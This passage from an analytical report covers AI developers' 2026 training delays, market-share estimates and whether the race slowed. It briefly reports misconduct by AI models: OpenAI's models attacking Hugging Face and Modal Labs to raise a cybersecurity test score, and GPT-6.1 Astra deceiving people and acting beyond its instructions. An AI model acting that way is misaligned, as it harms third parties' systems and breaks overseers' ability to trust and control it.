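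A company that trails the frontier still has to keep improving. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. A developer that stopped at today's level would soon compete with models that people can run at home. Epoch AI concludes that companies must keep building better models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' other software.

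### Delaying new models

OpenAI and Anthropic announced three large delays in the second half of 2026.

| Announced | Company | What it delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Frontier training | A security breach by its models, and signs that a coming model had dangerous hacking ability |
| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided not to release | Deception, and actions beyond what the model had been asked to do |
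| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | More time to improve security and alignment |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

The August delay followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. The company moved resources to safety work,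 according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The delay was short, and OpenAI launched Astra in early September.

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

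Weak demand doesn't explain that decision well. OpenAI had already paid to develop the model, and a company worried about sales would normally release a nearly finished product to recover some of the cost. But safety and commercial reasons overlap here, because a business wouldn't want to buy an agent that deceives its users or does things they haven't asked for.

Anthropic stopped earlier, before paying for the training run. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic kept selling its current models.

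Not everyone accepted the companies' explanations. In August Siegler listed some cynical alternatives: the leading developers wanted to keep competitors out, wanted to control their spending before going public, or didn't have enough computers. The spending theory fits poorly with Anthropic's accounts, since its compute costs kept rising steeply through September. A shortage of computers is plausible at OpenAI, but it came from too much demand.

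A company can also gain from a reputation for caution. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, but that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. This suggests that investors weren't alarmed, though one morning's trading proves little, especially as the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before.

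In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. That month, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If customers no longer cared which model was better, each developer could slow down alone and lose little business. Altman and Amodei's interest in coordinating suggests they still expect a company that slows down alone to fall behind its rivals, in sales or in the race for a larger prize.

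### How much the Anthropic delay changes

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small largely because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues.

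Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next, as an experiment. Lifland estimates that continuing this while AI was taking over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other.

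Amodei, by contrast, called six weeks "very substantial" and pointed out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both views can be right, because one company can lose customers through a delay that has little effect on when somebody builds a dangerous model. On Zhang and colleagues' estimates, a developer with 27 percent of the market would drop to about 21 percent if it fell six weeks behind.

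Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that an earlier round of temporary slowdowns was "a good first step". He wanted all the leading developers to slow down predictably and in ways outsiders could verify, rather than through one-off decisions.

### Whether the race slowed

Firms kept releasing new models despite these delays. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Neon ranked third overall, but as a coding agent it roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at about half the cost per task. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but was selling a successor less than two months later. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building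 smarter AI", while proposing limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

The number of releases is a poor measure of progress because many new models are cheaper versions rather than better ones. The three meanings of "slower" given earlier are a better basis for judging whether progress has slowed.

Spending hasn't slowed. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

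Progress in capability doesn't seem to have slowed either. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Google DeepMind, as described earlier, reported steady progress in October.

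The third meaning, a shift of effort away from capability, is the only one with some support. Companies emphasized cost more in 2026, and at least two of them moved people or computers to safety work. But no developer publishes how it divides research between cheaper models and better ones, and much of the work on cost also helps improve frontier models. So far the shift hasn't visibly slowed progress in the best models.

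### Telling the causes of a slowdown apart

If the race does slow, several signs would help to show why.

| | Buyers lose interest | Developers pause for safety | Government requires a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra price buyers will pay for the best model | Shrinks | Stays or grows | Stays or grows |
| Finished models | Developers sell them | Developers may hold them back | Developers need permission to sell them |
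| Researchers | Move to cutting costs or to other products | Move to safety work | Move to whatever the rules require |
| Who slows down | Most developers, in every country | Those that choose to | Those within the government's reach |
| What restarts the race | New uses for better models | Better safety results | Permission or a change in the rules |

The 2026 delays fit the middle column best. OpenAI held back a model it had already developed, and both companies moved resources to safety. Neither company attributed its delay to a government requirement, although the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release and Amodei wants a law imposing a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

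The price buyers will pay for the best model is the most useful sign of whether better models still pay, but the best estimates of it stop in May 2026, before that autumn's price cuts. There is some evidence that demanding buyers still need better models. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on work its own staff do, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

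The causes could also be mixed, because a developer loses less market share by pausing for safety when customers care less about capability. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the developer that fell six weeks behind would drop from 27 percent of the market to 21 percent. If customers were a third as sensitive to capability as Zhang and colleagues estimate, it would drop only to about 25 percent. Developers might then pause more often and sincerely give safety as the reason, even though weaker demand had made it easier to pause.
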